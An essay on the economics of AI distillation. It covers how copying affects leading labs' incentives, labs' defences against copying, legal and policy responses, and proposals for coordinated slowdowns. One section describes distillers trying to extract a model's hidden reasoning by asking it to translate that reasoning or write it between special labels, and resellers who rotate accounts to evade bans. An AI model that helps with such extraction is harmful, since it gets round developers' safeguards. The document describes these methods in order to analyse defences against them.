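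A leader may also keep some of its income after a rival matches it. Thompson (2026) points out in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that an open-weight model saves its users the cost of research but not the cost of running it. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half of what OpenAI charged for its Sol model, but K3 reportedly used many more tokens. If K3 needed twice as many for the same answer, customers would save nothing on output. In the example, a leader that kept half its monthly income for 6 months after losing its lead would earn another $90 million. Added to its income from the 4-month lead, that would make $210 million, just enough to pay for the model.

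### What other industries suggest

Aghion and colleagues tested their theory on 311 companies listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how low profits were relative to sales. Innovation peaked where profits, after subtracting the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, close to the median in their data.

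Innovation can also change competition, so they looked at privatisations, the European single market and monopoly investigations, which increased competition in different industries at different times. The inverted U remained, and it was steeper where companies were technologically close. It also appeared in a smaller sample that used research spending instead of patents, but that result was not statistically significant.

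Studies in other countries have had conflicting results. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, report that competition reduced innovation in American data but increased it in Spanish data. Another study they cite found a positive relationship between competition and innovation before 1982, when the United States set up a new appeals court that handles patent cases, and none afterwards. They conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well and that the average effect of competition is more often positive than negative. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 paper, so this assessment is not independent.

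The findings apply to AI only loosely, because they concern competition in general, and copying has a narrower effect. In the 2005 model, whenever a leader innovates, its follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. A leader that is one step ahead can't extend its lead, so it stops innovating. If distillation were instant and complete, it would likewise discourage leading labs from innovating.

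Leading AI labs haven't stopped investing. Copying takes time and is incomplete, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely with one another, so they would still need to get ahead of each other if Chinese labs stopped distilling their models. Much of their incentive to innovate may therefore come from close rivals that would exist without copying, while copying reduces the reward for innovating. Copying adds to the incentive mainly when it turns a distant follower into a threat to the leader's income.

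Another difference is that the British measure of competition was based on profits, while many AI developers lose money and depend on investors. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, found that state funds and subsidised compute help leading Chinese developers keep operating despite heavy losses. Such companies may keep investing when the inverted U predicts that they would give up. But a shortage of money can also hold research back. Griffith and Van Reenen cite a study of American price-fixing cartels in which companies innovated more while the cartels operated, apparently because higher profits paid for research.

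In politics, the more common argument is the appropriability one, that labs will invest less if others can copy their work. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a sponsor of the bill saying that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" and that distillation encourages stealing over innovation. This is a reasonable prediction about incentives, but it isn't evidence that any lab has cut its research.

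### How leaders protect their models

Developers' basic protection against copying is their terms of use, which commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. Anthropic also bars access from China. It says the three labs it accused in February used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around these rules. But developers permit some distillation. OpenAI, for example, offers business customers tools for making smaller versions of its models.

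Many labs also hide their models' full reasoning, because it is better training material than a summary. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured the difference by training student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, a student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

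Distillers have tried to recover the hidden text by asking a model to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, or to write it out between special labels. Anthropic now uses three layers of defence:

- New developer accounts can't edit the conversation history that Claude's newest models work from, and older models can't read the newer models' reasoning.
- Classifiers block attempts to extract the reasoning. Anthropic says they wrongly block fewer than one request in a thousand.
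- Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and since 24 September they have had to pay for blocked requests.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. Rivals may lose a smaller share of the benefit, because they can still train on final answers and summaries, and because Anthropic can't count extraction that it fails to detect.

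The defences also cost money. Anthropic says it has turned away paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens, and that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing. But *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that developers have strong incentives to stop distillation because helping a competitor costs them more than the extra sales are worth. Both can be right, because one lab gets the revenue while several share the harm. Suppose a distiller pays one lab $10 million for outputs and later takes $8 million of business from each of three labs, including the seller. The seller comes out $2 million ahead, but the three labs together lose $14 million.

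A distiller can also switch to whichever lab has the weakest defences, so labs have a reason to cooperate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes this coordination as part of a new round of American technology controls. CNAS proposes a shared database of digital fingerprints of suspicious prompts, so that labs could recognise the same campaign without showing each other their customers' text. As of June, though, xAI was not a member of the forum, and uncertainty about antitrust and privacy law was slowing cooperation.

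Distillation is hard to detect even with shared information. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that every method it describes also has harmless uses, such as asking a model to grade an answer and explain the grade. Resellers mix distillers' requests with ordinary ones and quickly replace closed accounts. CNAS found one reseller that lists a "ban cost" among its normal operating expenses.

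### Holding back the best models

A lab can prevent copying more completely by not selling access to its model. Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It said it did this because of the model's hacking ability, but the restriction also kept most rivals from training on the model's outputs.

The benefit may be short-lived. In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committees cite this as evidence that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled hacking skills from leading American models. But Anthropic had released the similarly capable Fable 5 in June, so the case doesn't show what Zhipu could have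 done without access to a model that capable.

Restricted release may also slow research outside the lab. Arrow warned that limiting the flow of information makes invention less efficient, because earlier discoveries are the main input to new ones, apart from talent. University researchers can't use a private model in their work, train other models on its outputs, look for its weaknesses, or build on its reasoning. The lab's own researchers can still use it to produce training data, so the lab's private models may keep improving while research elsewhere slows. If the lab sells the model later, the delay won't necessarily give it more time to sell the model before competitors copy it, because copying can begin on the day of release.

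### What the law covers

US law is clearer about how a distiller gets access than about what it learns. Several experts say nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Breaking the terms of use is a matter of contract law. Using false credentials may amount to wire fraud or unauthorised computer access, according to CNAS, but enforcing this abroad is hard. When Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

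*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered Anthropic's February accusations. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit at the time. Critics pointed out that the company had itself agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it downloaded their books from pirate libraries.

In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign distillers. The October bill, also before Congress, would have the government's standards institute write guidance on defences. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), as of mid-October the administration had not issued a comprehensive policy or put Chinese model developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. Listing them might not stop distillation, because the Commerce Department doesn't currently treat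 access to a model over the internet as a controlled export.

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict models. A law against fraudulent access would protect leading labs' rewards with little harm to others. A broad restriction on open-weight models would also cut off ideas that American companies use.

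### What flows back to the leaders

American companies make heavy use of Chinese developers' models. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures cited by Sequoia Capital. The House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. The committees concluded that companies choose these models for their low cost, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and that the United States lacks a competitive open alternative.

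Labs also adopt each other's methods. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra using the kind of multi-teacher distillation that Xiaomi had named, along with training text from DeepSeek. American companies could do this because Chinese developers had published their methods and models.

But most of these borrowers are not at the frontier. Airbnb can save money with a Chinese model without advancing AI research, and even NVIDIA's model learned from DeepSeek partly to catch up. The leading American labs publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much they borrow. In a rare disclosure, Musk testified that "Generally AI companies distill other AI companies" and, when pressed for a yes, answered "Partly". Interconnects' *The distillation panic* suggests that xAI is probably the largest company willing to distil from its competitors.

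Borrowing also depends on followers continuing to publish. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to build an economic model of why developers open their AI models. It estimates that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs, so developers must be counting on longer-term gains. The economic model covers only voluntary openness, so it can't show how unwanted distillation affects investment, but it suggests that developers could become less open if those gains don't appear. Some Chinese developers already require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

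### Competition or more compute

AI might be advancing quickly mainly because labs keep buying more compute. The effect of compute is hard to separate from that of competition, since labs buy chips partly because they fear falling behind, but the timing allows a rough test.

The American lead over China on the Epoch index had nearly vanished by January 2025. Growth in compute slowed around then, though it should have sped up if close followers push leaders to invest much more. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

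The figures don't clearly show that copying has increased or reduced leaders' investment, but they don't rule out an effect either. Growth rates tend to fall as an industry gets larger, chipmakers can produce only so much, and the figures include chips that run finished models. Without followers, growth might have slowed further.

The biggest recent change in method, reasoning models, also wasn't a response to DeepSeek's success, because OpenAI introduced them in 2024, before R1 came out. Competition with Anthropic and Google may have encouraged that work, but competition from a lab distilling the leaders' models can't explain it.

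Compute growth is probably the larger influence. Parrack's estimate of how research speed rises with compute implies that a leader would work about 10% faster if it raised its research compute by 20% in response to a follower, and about 60% faster if its research compute grew 2.5-fold. But compute doesn't explain everything, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused Anthropic's recent acceleration.

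### Agreeing to slow down

In September 2026, leaders of the main American labs discussed reducing the pressure of competition. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down together so that safety measures could keep up. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to waive antitrust law for certain safety talks. Altman said the work needn't wait for a waiver.

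Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of all paying customers. They allege an illegal agreement to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce". The suit relies on the claim that competition speeds up AI progress, but neither the filing nor the executives' public agreement shows how large that effect is.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that using it would push labs towards more reinforcement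 learning. A perplexity limit would also do little to directly restrict post-training, where labs make the most use of each other's outputs.

Whether followers would catch up during a slowdown depends partly on how much of their progress comes from the leader. Suppose both sides gain 12 points a year, the follower is 4 points behind, and the leader then halves its speed. If the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader also halves:

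| Follower's own progress | Progress derived from the leader | Follower's speed after the slowdown | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 months |
| 7 | 5 | 9.5 | 14 months |
| 0 | 12 | 6 | never |

So the more followers depend on copying, the safer it is for leaders to slow down. But if a follower has a backlog of outputs to learn from, its progress would slow later than assumed in the table.

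Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without falling behind because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. American labs could limit the compute they spend on research, still match Chinese labs' research speed, and use the rest to run more AI across the economy. A steadier pace might not be slower overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

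Parrack also considers the risk that China might pool its compute while American labs remain divided. If one American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as each Chinese lab, four Chinese labs working together would have slightly more than it does. Export controls might also fail. Even if they hold, Reuters notes that distillation could weaken their effect, because Chinese developers can draw on capabilities developed with American chips. The slowdown Parrack describes lets labs keep deploying their models, so rivals could keep learning from the outputs while the leaders held back their own research.
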